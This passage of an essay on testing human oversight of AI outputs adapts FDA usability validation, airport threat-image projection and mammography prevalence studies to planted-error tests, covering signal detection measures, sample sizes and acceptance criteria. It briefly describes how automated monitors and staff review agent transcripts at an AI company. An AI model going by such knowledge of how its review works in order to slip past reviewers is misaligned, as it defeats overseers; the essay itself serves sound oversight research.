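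Participants should also reflect the range of people within each group. A manager who asks for volunteers, or who picks the most reliable reviewers, will overestimate how well the group performs. People with the same job can perform very differently. In the doctoral thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) found marked differences in performance between individual airport screeners. For devices sold in the United States, FDA also wants participants who live there, because clinical practice, units of measurement and language vary between countries. A provider whose customers employ reviewers in several countries should take the same care over where participants live.

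FDA bars a device maker's own employees from taking part in these tests because they could bias the result, but it makes an exception where all the users are employees, as with equipment that only the maker's service staff handle. AI companies that oversee their own internal agents fit this exception, because no outsider could stand in for the staff who do the overseeing. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes this kind of oversight at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Automated monitors there flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them.

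The reason for excluding employees still applies inside such a company, because someone who built the monitor or wrote the planted errors knows where to look. The company should therefore recruit people who do the reviewing and leave out anyone who designed the agent, the interface or the test. A provider that sells its system to others can't use the exception. If hospitals buy the drafting tool, hospital physicians have to take the test, even if the provider employs its own doctors.

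### Training that has had time to fade

FDA considers a validation test invalid if the participants received different training from real users. The training's content, format and method of delivery should match what real users get as far as practicable, and if most real users would get little or no training, the participants should get none. If a company's reviewers normally watch a fifteen-minute video alone, it can't train test participants in a workshop led by the system's designer instead. Even reminding participants at the start of the session that the AI can be wrong is extra training, unless overseers hear that reminder at the start of every shift.

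FDA suggests waiting a day or more between training and testing when forgetting the training is a source of risk. Most oversight jobs carry this risk, since a reviewer who learns about automation bias in January may not encounter a dangerous error until June. The simplest solution is to recruit overseers who took the ordinary training months ago. The test protocol should describe that training and record how long ago they took it.

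### Workload, session length and thinking aloud

FDA asks device makers to reproduce any conditions that might affect use, such as dim lighting, several alarms at once, distractions and multitasking. An overseer's equivalents are a growing queue, a ringing phone and a colleague with a question. Pistillo and colleagues argue that the volume and speed of AI output force reviewers either to rubber-stamp the work or to pass the review to more AI agents. A test with an empty queue would remove that pressure, so it is better to set the pace from the logs of a busy day and interrupt participants about as often as colleagues interrupt them at work.

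Changing the model can considerably alter the reviewers' workload. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of how errors enter long agent tasks, cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, the first system needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the second needed 29.6%. A company that switched from the second system to the first would give its reviewers about a third more to read, so a test at the old pace would no longer represent the job.

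The test should include realistic time pressure even when speed is not a measure of success. FDA counts performance time only when speed matters clinically, as with a defibrillator, so a physician who takes four minutes to review a summary has not failed. But the test should allow her only three minutes if that is all she would have on the ward.

Session length is harder to settle. European rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes before they take a break or switch tasks. In a laboratory experiment that Buser reports, some screeners worked for an hour without a break while others took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes, and the breaks made no difference to performance. She and her colleagues then followed screeners at a European airport for four months, in sessions of up to 60 minutes. The share of threats they found fell with time only when they had many images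 to analyse per minute. A test that is too short or too slow could miss that decline. Overseers in the test should work at their busiest normal rate for as long as they usually do without a break, with some of the planted errors near the end.

Participants also need experience of an AI system that is usually right. A first-time user may expect mistakes that someone who has approved the system's work for months no longer expects. Existing users already have this experience. If the system is new, participants could first spend several days reviewing ordinary, mostly correct outputs.

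The order of the errors may also matter. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people judged an AI or other predictor less accurate after it failed on an easy task than after it failed on a hard one. An absurd mistake early in the session could therefore make participants suspicious for the rest of it.

FDA's ban on thinking aloud is especially important for overseers, because their task is mostly mental. A physician who has to say "the draft has 25 and the chart has 2.5" has made a comparison she might otherwise have skipped. Talking also slows her down. The facilitator should stay quiet, record the screen and keep questions for the interview. FDA allows participants to consult the instructions if real users would have them, but nobody should tell them to. They may also phone a help line if one exists, as long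 as the person answering is outside the room and does not guide them through the test.

### Real and constructed errors

Testers can take planted errors from the system's logs or construct them. Real errors have the system's own style and appear in a believable context, but those that somebody has already caught are probably easier to catch. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, faced the same problem when they tested radiologists on mammograms. Screening had detected some of their 50 cancers. Others were visible in retrospect on images taken one or two years before the diagnosis, which a radiologist had passed as normal. A hospital's equivalent of these missed cancers would be a signed discharge summary in which a later audit found a wrong dose.

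Constructed errors can cover dangerous cases that have not happened yet, and testers can control how hard they are to see. But they may look artificial. Airports add fictitious weapons to X-ray images, and Buser cites a finding that a third of these images look unrealistic, so screeners may be recognising flaws in the image instead of the weapon. Similarly, if a tester changes a dose in a letter by hand, the old dose may still appear two paragraphs later. Changing the model's input until the model makes the error itself is safer. Testers can then ask people outside the study to tell the constructed errors from real ones, and replace any that those people identify.

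A sensible set of planted errors uses real errors from the logs where available and constructed ones for the remaining critical classes. Testers should report results for the two kinds separately, since a large gap between them would suggest that the constructed errors are too easy or too hard to catch.

The testers must also decide the correct answer to each case before anyone takes the test. In the study by Evans and colleagues, biopsies had confirmed the cancers, and a mammogram counted as normal only if the woman showed no evidence of cancer for at least two more years. Proof this strong is rarely available for AI outputs. Two experts could instead judge each case independently, with the full record and no time limit, and the testers could discard any case on which the experts disagree. But this may remove the cases that overseers find hardest.

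The tester should specify what counts as catching the error. A physician might reject a summary because she dislikes its wording, without noticing that the dose is wrong. Evans and colleagues had radiologists mark the location of any lesion as well as decide whether to recommend further evaluation. An overseer could similarly mark the faulty line if the ordinary interface allows it. Otherwise the tester has to ask for the overseer's reason in the interview, because adding an "explain your reason" box would change the job.

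Correct cases need the same preparation as wrong ones. If every case with an invented patient contains an error, participants may learn to recognise the invented patients. Evans and colleagues disguised 50 normal mammograms as well as the 50 that showed cancer. Some of the correct AI outputs should look wrong, like the high but correct morphine dose in the risk table.

The planted errors in each critical class should vary in difficulty. Errors that everyone catches reveal little about where oversight fails, and a set of only the hardest errors would make oversight look worse than it is. An expert's guess at which errors are difficult is a reasonable start, but a formative evaluation is better because it shows which ones people actually overlook.

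### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual search, which means looking for a particular object in an image. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an early experiment with simulated baggage in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

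The mammography study by Evans and colleagues is the most useful for oversight because it took place partly in a working clinic. Over nine months, they slipped their 100 cases into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital, which raised the share of images with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the images contained cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

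The laboratory and the clinic differed in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. That is reasonable, though having a session set aside for reading may also have helped the radiologists in the laboratory. Either way, a laboratory test would have greatly overstated how well these radiologists did in their daily work.

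How rare each type of error is can matter too. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the searchers were playing a game with 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An overseer who often sees wrong doses might similarly overlook a rarer error, such as a summary that belongs to another patient, so a single error rate for the whole test can hide poor detection of rare errors.

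Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions, separates two possible causes. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell targets from everything else. The criterion is how much evidence they need before they report a target. If H is the share of targets reported and F is the share of harmless cases wrongly reported as targets, the usual measure of sensitivity is:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

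Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Someone who becomes more reluctant to report targets will miss more of them and raise fewer false alarms, with no loss of sensitivity. In an oversight test, H is the detection rate and F is the false rejection rate.

A change in criterion, the amount of evidence people need before they report a target, seems to explain most of the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals did not reliably differ from novices, so expertise may offer little protection. The true shift may be smaller, since small studies tended to find larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons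 had usable data.

Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that nothing was there. In some classification tasks without feedback, people have shifted the other way and begun to see targets in doubtful cases. Many AI overseers never find out whether an approval was correct, so the effect on them could be weaker than in laboratory studies.

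Adding reviewers does not necessarily solve the problem. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, examined experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed such a cell, the average student missed 51% of them, and a majority vote of seven students did worse than the average student. If three reviewers err independently and each misses a target with probability m, their majority vote misses it with probability 3m² − 2m³, which is greater than m whenever m is between one half and one. Letting any single reviewer stop an output would avoid this but would cause more false rejections. A company that relies on several reviewers should therefore test them together, combining their decisions by the same rule they use at work.

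No one appears to have repeated these experiments with overseers checking sets of AI outputs that have different error rates. Reading a letter or a command differs from searching an image, so the size of the effect could differ too. But the evidence is strong enough that a tester should not assume overseers who catch frequent errors will also catch rare ones.

### Realistic rates and measurable rates

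If one discharge summary in 1,000 contains a dangerous dose and a physician spends three minutes on each summary, she will see one about every 50 hours. A test at that rate would produce almost nothing to measure. If half the summaries contained errors, the test would be short, but the physician would soon become suspicious. In the mammography study, a test in which half the cases contained cancer would have produced a miss rate less than half that found in the clinic.

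If a test is run at a high error rate and the result is corrected afterwards, the corrected figure might help in planning a test, but it is too uncertain to use as the result. To make the correction, a tester would measure sensitivity in the laboratory and calculate how many errors people would miss with a stricter criterion. This assumes that only the criterion changes. Figures from Evans and colleagues give a d′ of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic, so the readers' sensitivity seems to have differed too. Buser adds that d′ rests on a statistical assumption that X-ray baggage searches do not meet, and recommends a different measure.

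Long sessions avoid the need for a correction. If 1% of requests were wrong, an engineer who handles 40 requests an hour would meet about three errors in an eight-hour shift. A company could run such a test over several days. The method quickly becomes impractical for rarer errors. Evans and colleagues rejected it for mammography because radiologists would have had to read thousands of normal images in the laboratory.

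### Fictitious weapons and blind samples

The alternative is to plant errors among the ordinary cases the overseer already reads in daily work. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a fictitious gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. According to Buser, about 1–4% of images are altered this way. When the screener reports the weapon, the system immediately reveals that it was fictitious. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must attend remedial training.

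An earlier analysis of up to seven months of airport results found them too inconsistent to measure individual screeners reliably. With a larger data set from a European airport, Buser and her colleagues found that around 100 fictitious weapons per screener gave acceptable reliability. They also compared the results with covert tests, in which people try to carry real threat items through the checkpoint, and concluded that projected images can be a valid measure of real detection. Detection rates are harder to find. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners, but this is an extreme figure, not an average from projected images.

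Outside bodies similarly test clinical laboratories by sending them samples whose contents the outside body already knows, then checking the reported results. In the open version, staff know which samples are tests and may take extra care with them. In the blind version, the test sample looks like any other patient's, so the result also reflects how the laboratory receives, labels and reports its ordinary work. Someone testing AI oversight can likewise send a planted error through the normal queue, with the normal priority and paperwork.

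Planted errors can change the performance they are meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for letters that appeared rarely, then added extra trials that always contained a target and revealed it afterwards. In one experiment, the share of real targets found rose from 68% to 76%. In another, which had two kinds of target, extra trials containing only one kind did not improve detection of the other. The feedback was not essential, so the benefit seemed to come from students believing that targets were more common.

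Similar evidence comes from people paid to label medical images. Epping and colleagues ran an experiment with 290 of them on a commercial platform that mixed images with known answers into the work. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the unlabelled images. When they made up 50% of the known-answer images instead of 20%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms.

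A company must therefore decide whether its planted errors will be permanent. Permanent planted errors are a protective measure and part of the final design, so the test should include them at the rate and with the feedback that overseers will get after the test. They should cover every critical class, or overseers may get better at catching only the planted kinds. If the company plans to remove the errors after the test, it should plant few and delay feedback until the study ends. Otherwise, overseers may be more alert during the test than afterwards. Chen and Howe report that the benefit of a burst of frequent targets wears off within a few dozen trials.

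### Testing in two stages

A two-stage test starts with a simulation and then plants errors in live work. The simulation includes frequent errors from every critical class, to test whether overseers can recognise them with the information on the screen. If they cannot, the company should change the design before going further. If they can, the tester plants fewer, similar errors in ordinary work over several weeks, at close to the real rate. The difference between the two results shows how much detection declines on the job.

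This order matches FDA's advice to run simulated testing before testing in actual use. Evans and colleagues did the reverse. They ran the laboratory session nine months after the clinical phase ended, which kept it from alerting the radiologists to the study cases. A company that starts with the simulation can reduce the risk of alerting its overseers by using different overseers in the live stage, or by waiting several months before it.

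The live stage will usually contain too few errors to give a separate result for each class of error, so most of the detail has to come from the simulation. Using both stages still seems best for critical errors that occur in fewer than about one in a hundred outputs. If one output in twenty is wrong, a simulation with errors at that rate is enough, and the added risk of planting errors in live work is hard to justify.

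### What overseers know about the test

People may work differently when they know someone is watching. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which video recording improved detection overall but did not remove the prevalence effect. FDA warns of a related problem in clinical studies, where participants are supervised more closely and trained differently than ordinary users.

In the first of two experiments by Chen and Howe, participants looked for a letter hidden in visual noise. In one condition the letter appeared in 4% of the images. In the other, the researchers announced that they had added many images with a target, which raised the share to 44%. Participants then took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image contained no target, compared with 13.5 seconds before the change. They probably found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms. The announcement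 and the extra targets came together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

Chen and Howe made the announcement because they thought nobody could deceive professional radiologists in a clinic. The mammography study suggests a compromise. Its radiologists had agreed to take part and knew a study was under way, but they did not know which cases belonged to it, and none reported recognising one. Each radiologist saw only about eight of these cases over nine months. People overseeing AI could likewise agree to a period of several months in which planted errors may appear, without being told when or how many.

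Testers can use logs to check whether overseers behaved normally during the test. Most AI systems record how long an overseer spends on each output and how often they reject one. If overseers take twice as long during the test as they did the month before, the company should describe the miss rate as a best case.

### Consent and safety in live work

An ethics board reviewed the mammography study, and every radiologist gave written consent. Evans and colleagues gave the cases invented names, birth dates and identification numbers, and blocked the cases from receiving any official interpretation. A radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report learned then that the case was not real. When a device is tested in actual use, FDA tells makers to consult their review board about informed consent, privacy and participants' safety.

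Planting an AI error requires a similar block after the overseer's decision. A planted discharge summary should belong to an invented patient, and the system should stop it before it reaches a pharmacy, even if the physician signs it. A planted command should run against a disposable copy of the database, or not run at all. The testers must try out the block first, because the test could cause an accident if the block fails. The overseer should see no sign of the block until their decision is final.

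Even a harmless planted error takes attention away from real work. A physician might phone a colleague about a patient who does not exist, or an engineer might wake the database administrator. Someone on duty should know about the test and be able to end it at once. Overseers might also dismiss a real error as another planted one, so they should follow the same procedure for both and find out which it was only after they have acted.

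Before they consent, overseers should also know who will see their results. An employer who judges individuals by a handful of planted errors would have far less evidence than the hundred or so that Buser recommends for each screener. Participants who fear punishment may also be less frank about why they missed an error, and the company needs those explanations to improve the design.

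## Setting sample sizes and acceptance criteria

Judging one overseer takes about 100 planted errors, but a validation test is for judging the whole arrangement, including the screen, the workload and the overseers as a group. The number of people and errors needed depends on the test's purpose. A hospital can learn a lot about what is wrong with its review screen from 15 physicians, but it needs many more trials (each one planted error shown to one overseer) to show that its physicians miss fewer than 5% of dangerous doses.

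### The minimum of 15 participants

FDA takes its minimum of 15 participants per user group, which may be higher for some types of device, from Faulkner's *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003), a study in which 60 people used a time-sheet program. Faulkner drew random sets of participants from the 60 and worked out what share of the program's known usability problems each set had found. FDA reprints the results for 100 sets of each size:

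| Participants in the set | Problems found by the worst set | Problems found on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 86% |
| 10 | 82% | 95% |
| 15 | 90% | 97% |
| 20 | 95% | 98% |
| 30 | 97% | 99% |

Testing five participants, which many designers had assumed was enough, gives unreliable results. Faulkner found that some sets of five revealed 99% of the problems and others only 55%. Doubling the number of participants from 15 to 30 raises the average share of problems found by less than two percentage points.

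The percentages count only known problems, so they don't reflect flaws that none of the 60 participants ran into. The minimum of 15 also rests on a single study of an office program, whose users were not looking for rare and dangerous mistakes. FDA calls it a "practical minimum" and considers it extremely difficult to calculate a statistically correct number for a particular device.

A simple formula shows what 15 people can and cannot reveal. If a flaw affects a share p of users, each participant escapes it with probability 1 − p, and all n participants escape it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them runs into it is therefore:

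1 − (1 − p)^n

A test with 15 participants has a 96.5% chance of revealing a flaw that affects 20% of users. The chance falls to 54% for a flaw that affects 5% of users, and to 14% for one that affects 1%. So if something about the screen leads one physician in twenty to overlook a wrong dose, a test with 15 physicians is almost as likely to miss the flaw as to find it. *Basing Acceptance Criteria on Inferential Statistics versus Qualitative Analyses*, a set of slides by Israelski, the head of human factors at the drug company AbbVie, applies the same formula to larger groups. The chance of finding the 5% flaw rises to 92% with 50 participants and 99% with 100.

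FDA objects that estimates of this kind assume that the probability of encountering a problem is known, fixed, and the same for every participant, and that problems do not affect one another. None of these assumptions holds in practice. Differences between problems can make the estimate much too high. Suppose that half the flaws in a review screen each affect 39% of physicians and the other half each affect 1%. The average is 20%, and someone who put that average into the formula would expect 15 physicians to find 96.5% of the flaws. They would actually find nearly all the common flaws but only 14% of the rare ones, or 57% overall.

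### Device tests without a pass mark

FDA accepts these limits because it regards the validation test as mainly qualitative. Observers look for the part of the interface that caused each use error, and do not try to measure how often the error happens or compare the count with a numerical limit. The results should show no use errors that could cause serious harm and that a better design could prevent.

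The number of errors alone doesn't determine whether a design is acceptable. In FDA's hypothetical infusion-line case, three errors lead to a redesign. In another, several participants skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger for a glucose test. They have read the warning and know the infection risk, but tell the interviewer "that's just not how I do it". FDA would accept the remaining risk, because further changes to the interface would probably not help and the meter's benefits outweigh the danger.

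Device makers used to propose numerical usability targets. Israelski gives the example of a pump that 90% of first-time users with minimal training should be able to program in under five minutes. Some makers announced that they had beaten such a target without explaining what happened to the users who failed. According to Israelski, FDA does not accept these targets in applications for approval, although it expects statistical criteria for sterility and drug stability.

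The international standard for usability engineering has also moved away from pass marks. Under the first edition, IEC (2007), a maker wrote acceptance criteria into its validation plan. If it met those criteria and followed the standard's process, the residual risk was presumed acceptable unless there was objective evidence to the contrary. IEC (2014), an amended version, kept this rule and included examples of objective and subjective usability goals, including a set for a home infusion pump. IEC (2015) replaced that version with the present standard, IEC 62366-1.

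A 2020 amendment removed the acceptance criteria from the clause on planning the final test, according to Emergo by UL's *2020 Amendments to IEC 62366* (2020). The clause now states that the test is meant to gather objective evidence that the residual risk from use is acceptable. The maker must also define correct use for each hazard-related use scenario. In effect, this determines what counts as success or failure in each scenario, but not how many failures are too many. The introduction to the European version, CENELEC's *EN 62366-1:2015/A1:2020* (2020), describes the amendment as correcting 22 issues without fundamentally changing the process. The Johner Institute notes that makers must now analyse difficulties and close calls in the final test as well as errors.

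The standard also demands less testing than FDA does. According to the Johner Institute, it does not require a test with representative users. Regulators who rely on it do not specify a sample size either, although *What is an appropriate sample size?*, a chapter on usability testing, describes an implied duty for manufacturers to match what others do. None of the changes Research Collective lists in FDA's 2026 revision concerns sample size.

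Even when the standard had pass marks, they would not have covered much of an overseer's work. Both the 2007 edition and its amended version excluded clinical decision-making about the use of a device, and a doctor deciding whether to believe an AI diagnosis is arguably making a clinical decision. A new part of the standard may cover such decisions. DIN's *IEC/CD TS 62366-3* records that work began in August 2026 on usability guidance for medical devices that use AI.

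### Whether oversight needs a number

There are good reasons to follow device makers in not setting a numerical pass mark. A pass mark gives a company a reason to stop looking for problems once it has passed. If the criterion is 90% detection and physicians catch 92% of the wrong doses, the company may never investigate the other 8%, even if all those misses come from one badly placed field that could easily be moved. The detection rate may also look more certain than it is. Overseers miss more errors when errors are rare, so a rate from a simulation does not carry over directly to daily work, where errors may be rarer.

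Cost is another reason. Israelski estimates that studies with the statistical power of a clinical trial would need hundreds or thousands of participants. He thinks a study with 45 to 90 participants and extensive questioning has a decent chance of revealing critical use errors. He works for a manufacturer and so has an interest in qualitative criteria, which he calls less burdensome for manufacturers, but a study with so many fewer participants would still cost less.

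One reason to set a numerical acceptance criterion is that FDA's standard of no preventable serious errors suits pumps better than human overseers. A designer can often make a use error on a pump impossible, so a good pump can meet the standard. But people who check enough AI outputs will always miss some of the wrong ones. An examiner who applied the standard strictly would fail almost all oversight, while one who applied it loosely could pass a company that argued each miss was unavoidable.

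The safety of an overseen system also depends on the proportion of errors that overseers catch. A hospital that relies on physicians to remove most of the model's dangerous doses needs to know roughly what share they remove. A single miss calls for the same interview with the physician whether it occurs in 15 trials or 300, but the implied risk to patients is very different. Langer and colleagues expect auditors to check properties such as a system's accuracy against quality thresholds, but find no clear standard for when oversight is "effective". Without a numerical threshold, two auditors could watch the same test and reach opposite conclusions.

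It seems best to require both numerical limits and an explanation of every miss. Before the test, the company sets the highest miss rate and the highest false rejection rate it will accept. After the test, it investigates every miss. The oversight fails if either rate exceeds its limit, but even if neither does, the company must fix any cause of misses that a better design could remove. This would prevent the tactic Israelski describes, in which a maker meets its target and ignores the failures.

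### Trials needed to show a low miss rate

Suppose that 15 physicians each see one wrong dose and all of them catch it. The hospital might be tempted to report a miss rate of zero. But if the true miss rate were m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials would be (1 − m)^n, which can be fairly high even when m is well above zero. The usual way to express this uncertainty is to find the value of m at which the chance falls to 5%:

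m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all 15 physicians in a test catch the dangerous dose, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 18%. The process could therefore still miss more than one dangerous dose in six.

To bring the bound below 5%, the hospital needs 59 trials without a miss. To bring it below 1%, it needs 299. If it allows for a miss or two, it needs more:

| Miss rate to rule out | Trials with no misses | Trials with one miss | Trials with two misses |
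|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The hospital should choose one column before the test begins. If it plans for 59 trials, sees a miss and then adds 34 more to reach 93, it gives itself a second chance to pass, and the 95% confidence no longer holds.

A plan that allows no misses can fail good overseers. With 59 trials, physicians who miss only 1% of wrong doses have a 45% chance of missing at least one and so failing the 5% criterion. With 124 trials and two misses allowed, they would pass 87% of the time. More trials therefore help the company avoid rejecting a good process, as well as protecting patients from a bad one.

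Under the numbers above, the company has to show that oversight works. Israelski also describes tests that reverse this burden of proof. The tester assumes that at least 90% of users succeed and gives up that assumption only if the failures clearly contradict it. With 15 participants, a design can pass with up to four failures. Israelski proposes these tests only for tasks that do not affect safety, and assumes that the maker has already improved the design through earlier tests. The restriction is sensible, because a design that 30% of users fail with would pass about half the time. For a critical task, a small test that produces no strong evidence of failure does not support a claim that overseers catch errors.

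Each critical class of error needs its own calculation. If physicians catch all of 59 planted errors, of which 50 are wrong doses and nine are missing allergies, the hospital has evidence about wrong doses but very little about allergies. With no misses in nine trials, the upper bound on the miss rate for allergies is 28%. A hospital that wanted to rule out a miss rate of 5% in each of six critical classes would need at least 354 trials, 59 for each class.

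### Repeated trials with the same people and errors

No hospital is likely to recruit 354 physicians, so each physician will have to check several wrong summaries. FDA allows repeated trials where they resemble real use. It would have each lay person try an emergency defibrillator only once, because a real emergency allows no second attempt, but it recommends repeated trials for devices that people typically use repeatedly. Repeated trials are appropriate for overseers because they repeat their task all day.

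However, 20 trials with one person provide less information than one trial with each of 20 people. A careful physician will catch most of her 20 errors and a hurried one will miss several, so a person's results resemble one another. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is zero if results from the same person are no more alike than results from different people, and one if they are identical. If each person has k trials, the total number of trials has to be divided by:

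1 + (k − 1)ρ

With 15 people, 20 errors each and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, so the 300 trials are equivalent to about 103 independent ones. If nobody missed an error, the upper bound on the miss rate would be about 2.9%, compared with 1% for 300 independent trials.

Testing more errors per person soon adds little. With the same correlation, 15 people can never provide more than the equivalent of 150 independent trials, however many errors each person is tested on, so they cannot rule out a miss rate of 1%. Spreading the trials over more people is better. Thirty people with ten errors each also complete 300 trials, but these are equivalent to about 158 independent ones.

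The value of 0.1 is an assumption. If nobody misses anything, the tester can't estimate from the results how much people differ, and has to take a value from earlier tests or choose a cautious one. At 0.3, the same 300 trials would be worth only about 45 independent trials. A formative evaluation with some difficult errors can provide a rough first estimate.

Results also resemble one another when different people see the same error. If all 15 physicians check the same 20 summaries, an unusually well hidden dose will defeat many of them, and an obvious one will defeat nobody. This matters if the hospital wants to draw conclusions about wrong doses in general and not only about the 20 it planted. With R people who each see the same C errors, the equivalent number of independent trials is approximately:

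1 ÷ [ρ₁/R + ρ₂/C + (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₂)/(R × C)]

Here ρ₁ is the correlation between results from the same person and ρ₂ is the correlation between results for the same error. If ρ₁ is 0.1 and ρ₂ is 0.2, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 53 independent ones. Doubling the number of people raises this to 69, and doubling the number of different errors raises it to 78. A tester who has recruited enough people may therefore gain more by writing new errors than by recruiting more people.

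Including a wider variety of errors also makes the test more likely to cover the types that physicians overlook. Suppose that one dangerous dose in ten belongs to a type that physicians almost always overlook. If the tester draws 20 errors at random from past cases, there is a 12% chance that none is of this type, and testing more physicians would then not reveal the problem.

### Detection and false rejection together

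Overseers could meet a criterion based only on detection by rejecting too many outputs. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing oversight with signal detection theory, which measures overseers' ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones separately from their readiness to reject. They apply it to both inaccurate and unfair outputs.

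Take a physician who catches 80% of the wrong summaries and wrongly rejects 10% of the correct ones. On the normal curve, 80% corresponds to 0.84 and 10% to −1.28. Her sensitivity, d′, is the difference between the two:

d′ = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12

The table compares her with three hypothetical colleagues:

| Physician | Detection rate | False rejection rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 80% | 10% | 2.12 |
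| Brown | 95% | 32% | 2.11 |
| Clark | 90% | 60% | 1.03 |
| Davis | 50% | 2% | 2.05 |

Clark catches more of the wrong summaries than Adams, but also rejects most of the correct ones and is much worse at telling the two apart. A hospital that looked only at detection would still prefer Clark. Brown is no better than Adams at telling them apart but is more willing to reject, and so rejects more of both the wrong and the correct summaries.

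Sensitivity would be an equally bad criterion by itself. Davis has almost the same d′ as Adams but lets half the wrong summaries through. The criterion should therefore set one limit for misses and another for false rejections. d′ is mainly useful for explaining why detection changed. If a new screen raises both detection and d′, physicians have become better at recognising errors. If it raises only detection, they have probably just become more suspicious.

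When overseers catch every error, d′ becomes infinite because no finite point on the normal curve corresponds to a rate of 100%. A common remedy is to add half a catch and half a miss before calculating the rate, which turns 15 out of 15 into 15.5 out of 16, or 97%. Testers then adjust the false rejections in the same way. With small samples, d′ depends heavily on this adjustment, so testers should also report the raw counts.

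The test must include enough correct outputs to measure false rejections. If overseers wrongly reject 10% of 100 correct outputs, the margin of error is about six percentage points. With 20 correct outputs, the margin is about 13 points, so the hospital could hardly tell a tolerable rate from an intolerable one. These margins assume independent trials and are wider when the same people do repeated trials.

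The plan should also define how to score an overseer who runs out of time. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a gate, where nothing happens until a person approves, from a switch, where the output takes effect unless a person stops it. If a distracted engineer doesn't respond at a gate, the command does not run, which counts as a false rejection if the command was good. With a switch, the command runs, and the same lapse counts as a miss if the command was dangerous. An engineer's scores could therefore shift considerably when the company changes from one design to the other, even if the engineer is just as attentive as before.

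### Deriving the criterion from risk

A criterion such as "under 5%" needs a justification, and the most direct one starts from the harm that would reach people. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs a month and 2% contain a serious error. Overseers then face 200 serious errors, and if they miss 30%, 60 get through.

The calculation can also start from the number the company is prepared to accept:

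highest acceptable miss rate = acceptable errors per month ÷ (outputs per month × share with a serious error)

If the company can accept ten serious errors a month, the highest acceptable miss rate is 10 ÷ 200, or 5%, and the company needs at least 59 independent trials to show that its overseers meet this limit. If it can accept only two, the limit is 1% and it needs at least 299 trials. If the company cannot afford the trials it needs, it should rely less on overseers, for example by using ordinary software to block the most dangerous outputs.

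The company should use the upper bound in this calculation rather than the observed rate. If overseers miss three of 100 independent planted errors, the observed rate of 3% suggests that six serious errors a month would get through, while the upper bound of just under 8% suggests about 15.

False rejections need a limit too. Of the 10,000 outputs, 9,800 contain no serious error. If overseers wrongly reject 10% of these, they send back 980 correct outputs a month while catching 140 real errors, so seven out of eight rejections are mistaken. If each mistaken rejection takes five minutes to sort out, the company loses about 82 hours a month. The people who deal with rejected outputs might also start to assume that the overseer is wrong, as users do with an alarm that keeps going off for no reason.

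Signal detection theory can help a company weigh missed errors against false rejections. Suppose the company tells these overseers to be stricter, and their false rejection rate rises from 10% to 20% while their ability to tell errors from correct outputs stays the same. Their miss rate would fall from 30% to about 17%, so they would let through about 33 serious errors instead of 60. They would also reject another 980 correct outputs, or about 37 for each additional error they caught. The change is worth making if a serious error does more harm than 37 false rejections, which is clearly true of a fatal dose of morphine but may not be true of a misfiled invoice.

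False rejections that could cause serious harm, such as lowering a high but correct morphine dose, need their own limit and test cases.

Risk-based criteria have two weaknesses. Someone still has to decide how many serious errors are acceptable, and the arithmetic can make that decision look more objective than it is. The criteria also allow a higher miss rate as the model improves. If the share of outputs with a serious error fell from 2% to 0.2%, overseers would face only 20 such errors a month, and a company prepared to let ten through could approve a miss rate of 50%. The company would then depend almost entirely on the model staying that reliable, but an update could bring the old errors back. A sensible plan therefore also sets a maximum miss rate that applies however reliable the model appears to be.

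The severity of the potential harm alone still determines whether the hospital must test the dose check, but the hospital can use the model's error rate to help decide how good the test result has to be.

### Comparisons with the AI alone or a person alone

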